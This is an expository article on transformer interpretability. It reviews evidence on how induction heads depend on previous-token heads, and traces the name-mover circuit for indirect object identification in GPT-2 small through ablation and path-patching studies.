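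In each model, some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to successors from the right kind of arrangement as the text went on. Those in earlier layers did not. The models needed their induction heads for the task. Ablating all of them reduced the two smaller models to chance and made the largest much worse, while ablating as many random other heads did little harm.

To find out where the heads got the wider context, the team trained simple classifiers on the output of every head to tell whether the current arrangement was the same as the one before it. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, one head whose classifier was over 90% accurate was head 13-4 (head 4 in layer 13, counting from zero), which attends to the previous token.

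The team ablated head 13-4 and observed the effect on 14-3, an induction head in the next layer. Head 14-3 still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current one, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose those from the right arrangement. If head 13-4 had been its only source of information about preceding tokens, it should have stopped finding successors. Some other component must therefore have supplied the basic information about preceding tokens, while head 13-4 supplied the wider context. Only the MLP of layer 13 lies between the two heads, so the ablation must have affected 14-3 either directly or through that MLP. This evidence is unusually specific for a whole-head ablation, but it covers only one pair of heads.

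Head 14-8 in the same model attends to a longer run of preceding tokens, which would suit it to matching longer stretches, though the only evidence for this is its attention pattern. It can't help head 14-3, because the two are in the same layer, but it could serve induction heads in later layers. Saanum and colleagues ablated all the heads with classifier accuracy above 85% as a group. Prediction became sharply worse in all three models, and much less so when they ablated the same number of random heads without this information. The group as a whole is therefore causally important, but the experiment doesn't separate the heads that look one token back from those that look further.

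In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured the attention of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. For each candidate position, Oskin counted how many consecutive tokens just before it matched the latest tokens in the text, up to and including the current one. A match of one token is the standard case, where A precedes the candidate. The measure is "lift", the attention on the candidate divided by the head's average attention at that distance, so a lift of 1 means no preference.

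| Heads in Mistral-7B | Lift, one token matches | Lift, two tokens match | Lift, three or more match |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,024, weighted by attention | 1.71 | 3.80 | 4.6 |
| Layer 18, head 0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 |
| Layer 18, head 2 | 15.9 | 79.7 | 86.1 |
| Layer 20, head 6 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 66.7 |
| Layer 22, head 29 | 3.2 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

Most of the increase in lift comes with the second matching token. The individual heads in the table belong to a group of 13 that specialise in copying from earlier occurrences of the current token. Lift more than doubled in all 13 when the match grew from one token to two. With three or more, it rose further in seven of them, stayed level in one and fell in five. These heads clearly respond to more than one preceding token, but there is little evidence that most of them need long exact matches.

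Oskin also used the weights to infer where such heads get their information. Of 248 heads that read this kind of information through their keys, 167 had their strongest source in the first two layers. Those source heads put 49% of their attention on the previous token, compared with about 2% for heads in general. Previous-token heads therefore seem to be important sources even for longer matches. But Oskin ablated no heads in this analysis, so both the lift figures and the inferred connections are descriptive.

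These heads also don't depend only on exact matches. Oskin compared 16 copying heads, chosen on part of the novels and tested on the rest, with a simple rule that picks the earlier occurrence of the current token with the longest matching run of tokens before it. In about a tenth of the cases where the heads suggested a continuation, they were right and the rule was wrong. In nearly 80% of those cases, the occurrence the heads copied from had no matching token before it. It usually came from the same scene or referred to the same thing. After "to pay the", for example, the heads copied "coach" from an earlier "to tell the coach", even though the word before "the" was different.

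## How far induction heads rely on previous-token heads in trained models

An induction head can get its information in several ways, so a particular trained model may not use the standard mechanism. Researchers have tested whether models use it by interfering with the signals between heads. Some experiments follow one connection at a time, while others remove every previous-token head at once. The most detailed evidence comes from small models.

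### Tracing the keys in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues carried out the most direct test as part of their work on IOI. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John occurs twice and "went" follows the first occurrence, so John plays the part of A and "went" the part of B. The induction heads of GPT-2 small attend from the second John to "went", just as they would in repeated random text. (Predicting "went" again would be no use here. Later heads use the output as a sign that John is the repeated name.)

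Under the standard mechanism, an earlier head copies information about the name before "went" to the position of "went", where it enters the induction heads' keys. To find that head, Wang and colleagues path-patched the earlier heads one at a time, letting each change reach only the induction heads' keys at "went". Two heads stood out, 4.11 (head 11 in layer 4, counting from zero) and 2.2, and patching either one lowered the logit difference. Both attend mainly to the previous token, and on random text they have the two highest previous-token scores in the model. The random-text test was separate from the path patching, so two methods independently identified the same two of the model's 144 heads.

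The same search on the induction heads' queries at the second John found no significant effect. GPT-2 small has the parts for query composition, including duplicate-token heads that attend from the second John to the first in this task. If the induction heads relied on those heads to locate "went", patching them should have misdirected the induction heads. The result is good evidence that these induction heads work by key composition, but it isn't conclusive, because it covers only one task and patching one head at a time can miss information that several heads supply in parallel.

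Wang and colleagues also measured how much the two previous-token heads contribute. They kept only the heads of their IOI circuit active, held all the others at their average output, and then removed 4.11, 2.2 or both:

| Heads removed from the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2.28 |
| 4.11 | 1.75 |
| Both previous-token heads | 1.31 |
| All four induction heads | 0.97 |

With both previous-token heads removed, restoring only 4.11 raises the score by 0.97 and restoring only 2.2 raises it by 0.44, so 4.11 contributes about twice as much. The intact circuit scores between 2.6 and 3.1, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. With either figure, removing the two previous-token heads lowers the score about four fifths as much as removing the induction heads. Most of the induction heads' contribution in this circuit therefore depends on these two heads.

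The whole model may depend on the pair less than the circuit does, because the experiment had already switched off any heads outside the circuit that could supply the same information. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the whole model very differently. Each of the four sets they list includes 4.11, 2.2 or both. But these sets mix several types of head, so they don't show whether other heads supplying the same information explain the difference.

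### Looking for the link in the weights

The same connection has been harder to find without running the model. Merullo and colleagues scored heads component by component, but these scores failed to pick out key composition, for which their example was head 4.11 and head 5.5, an induction head in the IOI circuit. Their example of query composition involved an inhibition head with 64 components that each write along a single direction, and one of these scored five standard deviations above the average.

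This is likely because the two kinds of head send different amounts of information. An inhibition head can work largely by signalling the first or the second of two names, which takes only one dimension. A previous-token head has to distinguish thousands of possible tokens, so it probably writes its signal across many directions, and no single component then dominates the score. Path patching had already shown that head 4.11 affects the induction heads' keys, so the failure probably reflects a limit of the method rather than a missing connection.

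Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, had more success with whole matrices (this is not the Wang who led the IOI research). Wang also used Elhage and colleagues' composition score, here called C, and added an exact baseline. If the two heads' directions were unrelated, C² would average 1 divided by the dimension of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small that is 1/768, which corresponds to a C of about 0.036.

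Between 70% and 89% of head pairs were far from this baseline. Some pairs align strongly, and others align less than chance would predict. Scores that differ from chance are therefore too common to show which heads work together. The very strongest scores, however, recovered the known induction circuits, even though Wang had not specified which behaviour to look for.

Wang also used the scores to sort heads into communities, then ablated the one containing all five induction heads Wang had listed. This reduced the model's in-context copying by 94.7%. But the ablation removed the induction heads themselves, so it can't show how much they depend on the heads that feed them.

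Another of Wang's experiments suggests that induction heads need more than the previous-token mark. Wang pooled the scores of all heads to find two dimensions of the residual stream that many of them share. Deleting these dimensions removed 82% to 96% of the induction ability of six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Two dimensions can hardly distinguish thousands of tokens reliably, so they probably carry a simpler signal that induction also requires.

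### Testing the simple account in a two-layer model

Path patching can show that a connection matters, but not that it is enough to explain the behavior. Causal scrubbing and the test of path hypotheses by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues both check a complete explanation by replacing everything it treats as irrelevant with values from an unrelated text.

Researchers applied causal scrubbing to an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads. They identified two induction heads in the second layer and one previous-token head in the first. They tested the model only on predictions that follow tokens chosen because induction tends to help after them. The model's average loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.160 on these predictions. When they replaced the induction heads' output with their output on an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. The gap of 0.053 is the induction heads'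 contribution, and the researchers scored each explanation by the percentage of this gap it recovers.

The simple account of induction makes a claim about each of the induction head's three inputs:

- The query depends only on the current token.
- The key depends only on the previous-token head, which always reads the token one step back.
- The value depends only on the attended token.

The claim about the query scored 51% when tested separately, the claim about the key 79%, and the claim about the value 90%. When the researchers tested all three together, the score was only 35%.

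The claim about the previous-token head was fairly well supported. Nearly four fifths of the induction heads' contribution remained when their keys could use only that head, and when that head could perform only its textbook function. The claim about the query had the weakest support, although descriptions of induction usually assume it.

The researchers then widened the account step by step. In this table, each row keeps the additions from the rows above it:

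| Addition to the account | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple account) | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| The other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from an unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Tokens up to two places back, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| A corrected version of three heads that attend to copies of the current token, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
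| Changes in the previous-token head's attention at certain words and punctuation marks, for keys | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first addition made the largest difference. Many first-layer heads pay some attention to the current token in any text, and each adds a transformed copy of that token to the residual stream. The induction heads apparently learned to use these copies along with the original. Because the attention patterns came from an unrelated text, this step could restore only what the first-layer heads do on average across texts.

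The second addition lets the induction heads match more than one token, which requires both the query and the key to contain information about preceding tokens.

The third addition corrects an error caused by the borrowed attention patterns. Three first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token, and a pattern from another text directs their attention to the wrong places. In this model, values contain no information about position, so a first-layer head copies the same thing from an earlier "Democratic" as from the current one. The researchers could therefore treat these heads as if they attended only to the current token, which raised the score for the query from 87% to 97%. For the same reason, these heads couldn't pass on the location of an earlier A, so the induction heads' queries depended on first-layer heads but not through the position-based form of query composition.

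The last addition concerns the previous-token head, which doesn't always attend one step back. In "I've", for example, it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". It also behaves unusually after "a" and "an", and at "to" and full stops. The researchers divided positions into typical and atypical ones, and took the head's attention only from positions of the same kind. They considered this division crude, but it raised the score for the key by three points. Leaving the real attention patterns of the previous-token head and the three copy-seeking heads in place scored slightly higher, at 91% overall, but explains less about what those heads do.

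In this model, the previous-token head supplies most of what the keys need, and other heads supply the rest. The scores show that the whole collection of paths is nearly enough, but not that every added path is necessary. They also come from one small model without MLPs, on tokens that favour induction.

### Removing all the previous-token heads

In larger models, researchers have mostly removed previous-token heads as a group. Xu did this in three models with about one billion active parameters. The test consisted of 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each of which contained a random pair A B and ended with a second A. The model was right if B was its top prediction. Xu set the output of all the previous-token heads above the selectivity threshold to zero:

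| Model | Previous-token heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reported random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Removing these heads almost eliminated induction in all three models, as the standard mechanism predicts. But several problems make the result much weaker than it looks.

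Even before the ablation, Pythia 1B got only 81 of the 2,000 sequences right, OLMoE 96 and OLMo 20. This is far more than random guessing would get, since A and B came from a pool of 9,900 tokens and a guess would be right about 0.01% of the time. But the intact models still failed at least 95% of the time, so the test provides little evidence about how much induction depends on these heads where it normally works well.

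The controls are a more serious problem. The figures in the last column are identical to those Xu reports for a different experiment, which removed three or four induction heads from each model. A proper control for this experiment would remove eight or nine random heads from the layers that contain the previous-token heads. That would be very unlikely to give the same accuracy in all three models, so Xu probably reused the figures. The choice of layers matters because most of the previous-token heads are in the first four layers, where removing random heads can also do a lot of damage.

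Even if the reported controls were the right ones, they would give little support for the claim that induction heads rely on previous-token heads in OLMoE. Removing the previous-token heads lowered the model's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, but removing random heads lowered it by 3.5, so most of the loss could be general damage from removing heads.

A single random draw can also mislead, as the varied results for Pythia 1B showed. Xu ran the same control for a broader set of induction heads eight times in the other two models as well. Accuracy ranged from 0.75% to 1.95% in OLMo and from 3.85% to 15.6% in OLMoE. The results for the previous-token heads are lower than all of these, which is encouraging. But these draws didn't come from the layers of the previous-token heads either, so they can't replace the missing control.

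In OLMo and OLMoE, some heads belong to both the previous-token group and the induction group, so removing the first group also removes part of the second. This could have a large effect in OLMo, where ablating just two induction heads reduced accuracy to 0.05%. Pythia 1B has no overlap, which makes its result the least confounded of the three, although it also lacks a suitable control.

A test on a larger model avoids some of these problems. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines how Gemma-2 9B, an open model from Google, handles "off-by-one addition". After examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, the model adds one to the correct sum of a new problem. The task resembles induction, but the model must carry over an operation from the examples instead of a token.

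Ablating the previous-token heads almost completely restored the model's default behaviour, ordinary addition. The model lost the pattern from the examples but could still add, so the effect was fairly specific. General damage would be more likely to produce a variety of wrong answers. The heads also conveyed different information, which suggests that they are not just interchangeable copies. But the experiment treats the heads as a group, and it concerns a relative of ordinary induction.

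### Single heads or groups

Removing a group of heads can't show which previous-token head supplies which induction head. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* maps these connections in an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads, trained on images instead of text. The model sees two images, each followed by a label, then one of the images again, and has to give the matching label. An image therefore corresponds to A and its label to B. The intact model is right 99.99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels.

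The researchers first removed each first-layer head separately. Of the three previous-token heads (1, 2 and 5), only head 2 seemed to matter much. They then did the opposite and kept just one head in each layer. To test only where the second-layer head attended, they held its values at what they would be in the intact model. Now all three previous-token heads proved useful:

| Previous-token head | Induction heads it can support |
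|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | 1 and 3 |

The best pair, previous-token head 2 with induction head 3, reached 90% by itself. Induction head 3 works with any of the three previous-token heads, so removing one of them can leave it almost unaffected. Removing only one head at a time would have wrongly suggested that previous-token heads 1 and 5 are irrelevant.

The induction heads' attention depends heavily on the three previous-token heads, but not only on them. When the researchers removed all three and again kept the second-layer values intact, accuracy fell to 69.87%, still well above 50%. Removing the other five first-layer heads in the same way left accuracy at 99.32%, but removing all eight reduced it to 11%. The other five must therefore also help direct attention, though accuracy barely depends on them while the previous-token heads are working.

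Accuracy stayed at 99.85% when all three previous-token heads were removed but the second layer's attention patterns were kept as they were in the intact model. The previous-token heads therefore contribute almost entirely through their effect on those patterns. This division of labour may be so clean partly because the training task requires only induction.

Language models show signs of similar redundancy. Xu removed three previous-token heads one at a time from a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters. Induction accuracy was 16.1% before any removal and fell by at most one percentage point each time, whereas removing any one of three induction heads lowered it by five to ten points. Other previous-token heads may have made up for the loss, or the three heads may never have contributed much, since the model's strongest previous-token head was not among them.

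An induction head can only depend on previous-token heads in earlier layers, so a model's strongest induction heads do not always depend on its strongest previous-token head. In OLMo, the strongest previous-token head is in layer 11, but the two induction heads that account for nearly all of the measured ability are in layers 2 and 4. Those two heads must depend on weaker previous-token heads or on other sources.

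A single previous-token head can nevertheless dominate. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studies small masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens and can use the tokens on both sides. In every training run, the first layer had one dominant previous-token head and one dominant next-token head, which attends one step forward. A group of second-layer induction heads read from these two heads and put between 25% and 70% of their attention on the token to copy. The highest figure for any head outside this group was about 3%.

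In these models, the previous-token head also helps form the induction heads' query. In ordinary induction, the current token A provides the query, but a hidden position has no token of its own, so an earlier head must first bring in information about a neighbour. The largest part of the induction heads' attention score came from the same first-layer pathway supplying both the query and the key, which combines query and key composition.

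In the training run that the paper presents as representative, removing either of the two dominant first-layer heads lowered the induction score far more than removing any other head in that layer, and shifted the prediction towards the answer favoured by the other pathway. In this run, one previous-token head is indispensable to its pathway, but it supplies several induction heads, so even here the heads are not paired one-to-one.

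The dependence is therefore best described as one between groups of heads, with some heads mattering much more than others. If removing one previous-token head leaves induction intact, the induction heads may still rely on the other previous-token heads. To show that a particular pair works together, researchers have to test the connection between them, preferably both with the other previous-token heads active and with them switched off.

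## The chain of heads behind name movers in GPT-2 small

In the IOI task, the induction heads of GPT-2 small are in the middle of a longer chain. Previous-token heads supply their keys, and the induction heads' output helps the name-mover heads at the end of the chain pick "Mary" over "John".

Wang and colleagues generated their IOI sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. In each sentence, a first clause introduces two names, a second clause repeats one of them, and the right answer is the other. GPT-2 small gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A simple procedure would solve the task: list the names, discard any that occur twice and output the one that is left. The team identified 26 heads that seem to do something close to this, and sorted them into seven classes:

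| Class | Heads | Active at | Attend mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first John |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second John | first John |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second John | "went" |
| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second John |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | Mary |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | Mary |
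| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies |

With only these heads active and the rest fixed at their average output, the logit difference stays at 87% of its normal value. The list is probably incomplete, though, because removing certain sets of heads left the logit differences of the circuit and the whole model as much as 3.09 apart.

### From the first John to the final "to"

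In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the information passes through four links:

1. At "went", the previous-token heads attend to the first John and copy information about it. This enters the keys of the induction heads (key composition).
2. At the second John, the duplicate-token heads attend to the first John, and the induction heads attend to "went". Both types write a signal that the name has occurred before and where. The inhibition heads pick this up through their values (value composition).
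3. At the final "to", the inhibition heads attend to the second John and copy the signal there. It enters the queries of the name movers (query composition).
4. The name movers, also at the final "to", now attend to Mary more than to John and copy her name to the output.

The third link has to use the queries. The vectors at Mary and at the first John can't contain anything about the second John, which comes later in the text, so their keys are the same whichever name is repeated. If a name mover attends to Mary rather than the first John because John is repeated, the information about the repetition must be in its query.

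Wang and colleagues traced the chain backward from the output. They first path-patched every head's direct route to the logits. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The first three heads, the name movers, put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name. To check that they copy names in general, the team took the vector at a name after the first MLP, passed it through a head's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of cases for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the model's predictions and so limits the loss from confident mistakes.

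Next, the team patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. Patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention from Mary towards the first John, so Wang and colleagues named the four inhibition heads. On average, they put 51% of their attention on the second John.

The inhibition heads' inputs came mostly through their values. Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 had clear effects through the values. Three heads with less distinct attention patterns (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) helped through the keys instead. Patching the inhibition heads' queries had no significant effect.

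The team also removed whole classes of heads from the isolated circuit, which normally has a logit difference between 2.6 and 3.1. The logit difference fell to 0.97 without the induction heads, 0.60 without the three duplicate-token heads, and 0.24 without the four inhibition heads. The losses from removing the induction heads and the duplicate-token heads add up to more than the circuit's entire logit difference, so each type must contribute more when the other is present.

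### Is the signal a name or a position?

An inhibition head could steer the name movers away from "John" by passing on the name itself, which would make them avoid it wherever it appears, or by passing on its position, which would make them avoid any name found there. Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal.

To separate the two, they ran the model on the original sentence but took the inhibition heads' output from an altered one. Replacing the names with random ones while keeping the pattern of repetition preserves the position signal but makes the token signal useless. Swapping Mary and the first John does the opposite. John is still the repeated name, but his first occurrence is now where Mary was, so the position signal is wrong. By combining such changes, the team tested six cases:

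| Token signal | Logit difference, correct position signal | Logit difference, inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal makes the model prefer the wrong name whatever the token signal is. Inverting only the token signal halves the logit difference but leaves the preference intact. Wang and colleagues summarise the six results as

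logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

where each signal counts as 1 if correct and −1 if inverted, and a random token signal counts as 0. The position signal is therefore more than twice as strong. The formula comes out slightly too low in all six cases, by 0.28 on average, which suggests that a small part of the preference doesn't depend on either signal.

The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads earlier in the chain. Patching these heads with output from sentences with altered positions lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the inhibition heads. Patching them with output from sentences that repeated a different name in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore pass on the repeated name's position but very little about which name it is. The inhibition heads presumably get the token signal directly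 from the second John, since they attend to it.

It is less clear what "position" means here. Adding words at the start of the sentence made almost no difference (3.57, compared with 3.56), so the signal can't be an absolute position. Wang and colleagues expected it to be mostly the distance between the two Johns. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) instead concludes that the signal encodes whether the repeated name came before or after "and". Its evidence comes from trained sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's output into a small number of active features. The test with added words doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because it changes neither the distance nor the order. A before-or-after signal would also fit the earlier finding that much of an inhibition head's effect can come from a single dimension.

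### Backup name movers

Removing all three name movers barely affects the whole model, because other heads compensate. After the removal, the team labelled eight heads with a direct effect on the output as backup name movers, using a 2% cutoff that they describe as arbitrary. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names, 11.2 attends more to the first John, and 9.7 attends to the second John and lowers its logit. In the isolated circuit, removing the name movers leaves a logit difference of 2.11. Also removing six of the backup heads, one after another, reduces it to 0.81.

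Backup heads therefore distort ablation results in two ways. The name movers look almost unnecessary if only they are removed, and each backup head looks unimportant as long as the name movers are working. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, describe the general problem. A head's importance can be measured by spoiling its output in an otherwise normal run, or by restoring only its output in a run on a spoiled sentence. The two results differ by an interaction term:

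effect of removing the head = effect of the head alone + interaction

Suppose either of two heads alone raises the logit difference by 3, and having both raises it no further. Removing just one of them then has no effect, so the interaction is −3. If instead neither head has any effect alone but the two together raise the logit difference by 3, removing either one lowers it by 3, and the interaction is +3.

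Backup name movers are like the first pair, in that a negative interaction hides their contribution in normal runs. Duplicate-token and previous-token heads are like the second pair, with almost no effect by themselves. This makes sense because the spoiled sentence contains three unrelated names, and a signal to avoid one position can't favour Mary over John when neither is in the sentence. Across all the heads in GPT-2 small, the two ways of ranking importance had a correlation of only about 0.51.

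Groups of heads also interact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by about 4.7. With the circuit ablated, the other 118 heads together therefore shift the logit difference by about 1 toward the wrong name.

It is natural to imagine backup heads as spares that switch on when the name movers fail. Wang and colleagues suggested that the model might have learned this from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They paired IOI sentences that differ only in which name is which, and changed the output of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 gradually from its value in one sentence to its value in the other. On their scale, λ = 1 is the normal output, λ = 0 is the midpoint,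 which favours neither name, and λ = −1 is the output from the partner sentence. At each step they measured how much each later head contributed to the right answer. If a spare head switched on, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. Instead, most contributions followed a straight line:

contribution = constant + γλ

Seven of the ten heads that the change could reach fitted this law, and all seven had a negative γ. They already counteract the name movers in the normal model, and they do so less as the name movers' signal weakens. The negative name mover 10.7 has by far the steepest slope, −0.886, so its contribution to the right answer rises by about 0.89 as λ falls from 1 to 0. The next steepest slope, for backup head 11.2, is only −0.127. Earlier research had found that head 10.7 suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, so when the name movers write less of "Mary",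 it has less to suppress. Wang and colleagues had already seen a sign of this when they removed the name movers and 10.7's effect on the logit difference turned from negative to positive.

The result is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for these heads, but it doesn't explain all of the compensation. Backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no reliable response. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the two altered name movers, so the experiment couldn't test them. The exact form of the law is uncertain because the extra doses used to check it lay between the ones used to fit it, where many smooth curves would look similar. Ahmad and colleagues also found larger slopes in heads whose query weights were better aligned with the name movers' output. The keys and values showed no such pattern. With only ten heads, this is suggestive at best, but it is consistent with the idea that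 the name movers' output helps determine where the late heads attend.

Neither the name movers nor the backup heads can replace the inhibition heads. When Wang and colleagues removed inhibition from the circuit, its logit difference fell to 0.24, even though all the name movers and backup heads were still in place.

### The same route in the weights

Path patching shows that one head affects another, but not which parts of their weights are responsible. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) splits the 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. Each component reads one direction, writes another and is active only on certain tokens. Two components in different layers are strongly connected if they are active together and the later one reads the direction that the earlier one writes.

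In the sentence about Mary and John, the team traced a route from head 3.0 through 8.6 to 9.6:

- In duplicate-token head 3.0, one output component is active on repeated names and tokens. In separate tests on random tokens and lists of names, it was among the two components that responded most strongly to repetition.
- This component, together with one from induction head 5.5, is among the strongest inputs to two value components in inhibition head 8.6. Those two respond to names and pronouns, and more strongly to repeated ones.
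- Three output components of head 8.6 then feed two query components in name mover 9.6. One of the three suppresses certain names.

The route follows the same order that path patching found, with value composition into head 8.6 and query composition into head 9.6. The agreement is meaningful because the method learned the components without information about which heads belong to the circuit, although the team used the known circuit to decide where to look.

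Some of the evidence is causal. Deleting one pair of query and key components from head 8.6 removed most of its attention to the second John, and a similar edit to head 9.6 moved its attention away from Mary. These edits test how each head directs its attention, but the evidence for connections between heads comes from the overlap scores, which leave out the rescaling that GPT-2 applies before each layer.

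The components are also less specific than the task requires. Cao and colleagues found nothing in head 9.6 that represents "Mary" in particular. Its most influential value component responds to women, raising the logits of female names and lowering those of male ones. This is enough to distinguish Mary from John but not from Anna. GPT-2 small gets nearly all random pairs of names right, including same-gender pairs, so the decomposition must have missed a more precise part of the mechanism.

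### What a name mover does without inhibition

A name mover that gets no inhibition signal can still find and copy names, though it may copy the wrong one, whereas an induction head can't find the token it should copy without information about preceding tokens.

Several of the results above support this. The copying test used vectors from the first layer, before any inhibition head, and the name movers still reproduced the name almost every time. When both inhibition signals were inverted, the name movers attended to the first John and copied his name instead. Without inhibition heads, the circuit's logit difference was close to zero, as expected if the name movers copied both names about equally. Most name movers also raise the logit of the correct next token on repeated random text, where there is no pair of names to choose between.

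So a name mover needs inhibition heads only when a sentence contains several names and the rest of the sentence determines which one to copy. If there is only one name, it could presumably copy that name without them. An induction head, by contrast, needs information about the preceding token to perform its basic function.

### Sentences that repeat both names

If inhibition removed every repeated name, the model should fail when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the added sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time, so the extra sentence itself was not the problem.

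The model therefore does worse, as the circuit predicts, but still much better than the simple procedure, which would have no names left. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the model with the isolated circuit on similar texts. One version inserts "Mary was happy" after the trip to the store, so Mary is mentioned twice, and another adds "Mary sat on a bench" for a third mention.

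| Mentions of Mary | Whole model | Original circuit | Circuit with added paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit outperforms the model it is supposed to explain. This is an artefact of how researchers isolate a circuit. They cut every path outside it, and in the original circuit only the second John has a path into the duplicate-token heads. The later mentions of Mary can't trigger inhibition, so the circuit always suppresses John and always looks right. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after the label S2 for the repeated subject.

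Restoring the paths from the later mentions of Mary brought the circuit's scores down to a little under 80% of the model's. The team then repeated the path-patching search on the new texts and found the same 26 heads. At the second Mary, the duplicate-token and induction heads pushed the model significantly toward the wrong answer, because their signal leads the inhibition heads to suppress the right one. These heads therefore detect repeats of both names, and the model's choice depends on which signal is stronger.

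Inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second Mary and the second John, while inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attend mostly to John. This probably explains why the model remains fairly accurate. Nainani and colleagues suggest that previous-token head 2.2 also affects which name the model chooses, because this head attends much more to whichever name comes first in the text, and the model does better when that is Mary. This evidence comes mainly from attention patterns, so head 2.2's effect on the choice remains a hypothesis.

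An informal experiment in August 2026 tested a much less prominent duplicate by comparing texts such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" with versions that had a neutral name such as "Cedar Park". Over 128 matched pairs, the model's accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 94.5%, a difference of about one pair. The average logit difference fell by 0.23, a small drop but unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.002).

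The duplicate-token heads put more than half of their attention from the extra Mary on her earlier mention, compared with almost none from "Cedar". But the inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second John, so little of the extra signal could reach the name movers. The experiment measured attention without patching any connections, so it can't prove this explanation. It does show that detecting a duplicate isn't enough to suppress it. The inhibition heads also have to attend to the position where the duplicate signal is stored, and no one has fully explained what determines where they attend. They may attend more to a name that is the subject, which would fit the larger errors with "Mary had a good day", but neither experiment tested this directly.

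### The smallest model that solves a reduced task

A model can also solve a simple form of IOI without any such chain. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models without MLPs on sequences consisting only of a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them and an end marker. The model must then give the name that was not repeated, so "Mary John John" should lead to "Mary", and "Mary John Mary" to "John". With six names there are only 60 possible sequences, and the models saw all of them in training.

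A one-layer model with a single head learned to predict one of the two people's names, but gave each a probability of about 50%. A one-layer model with two heads and no more parameters got every sequence right. This was the smallest model that succeeded.

It has no working equivalent of the previous-token, duplicate-token, induction or inhibition heads. All of these help by passing information to a later head, and this model has no later head. Instead, the two heads add their outputs. The first attends to the two opening names and writes roughly their sum. The second attends mostly to the repeated name in third place and writes something close to the right name minus the wrong one. For "Mary John John", this gives

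(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 × Mary

The real outputs are less tidy, since the second head also writes some of the sum.

This differs from what inhibition heads do. In a one-layer model, the end marker's scores for the two opening names can't depend on which name comes third, so the repetition can't make either head shift attention from one to the other. Adhikari reports that the second head, averaged over all the sequences, attends more to the unrepeated name, but that can happen without such a shift. If a head scores some names higher than others, it splits its attention between the two copies of a high-scoring name that occurs twice, but gives all of it to one that occurs once.

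The model therefore has to identify the repeated name, as any model would, but it uses that information to cancel a name instead of redirecting a name mover. This shortcut relies heavily on the rigid format, where the repeated name is always in third place and a head can find it by position alone. When Adhikari trained the same model without position vectors, accuracy fell to about 70%. In ordinary sentences the repeated name can be almost anywhere, and the study didn't test whether two heads would still be enough.

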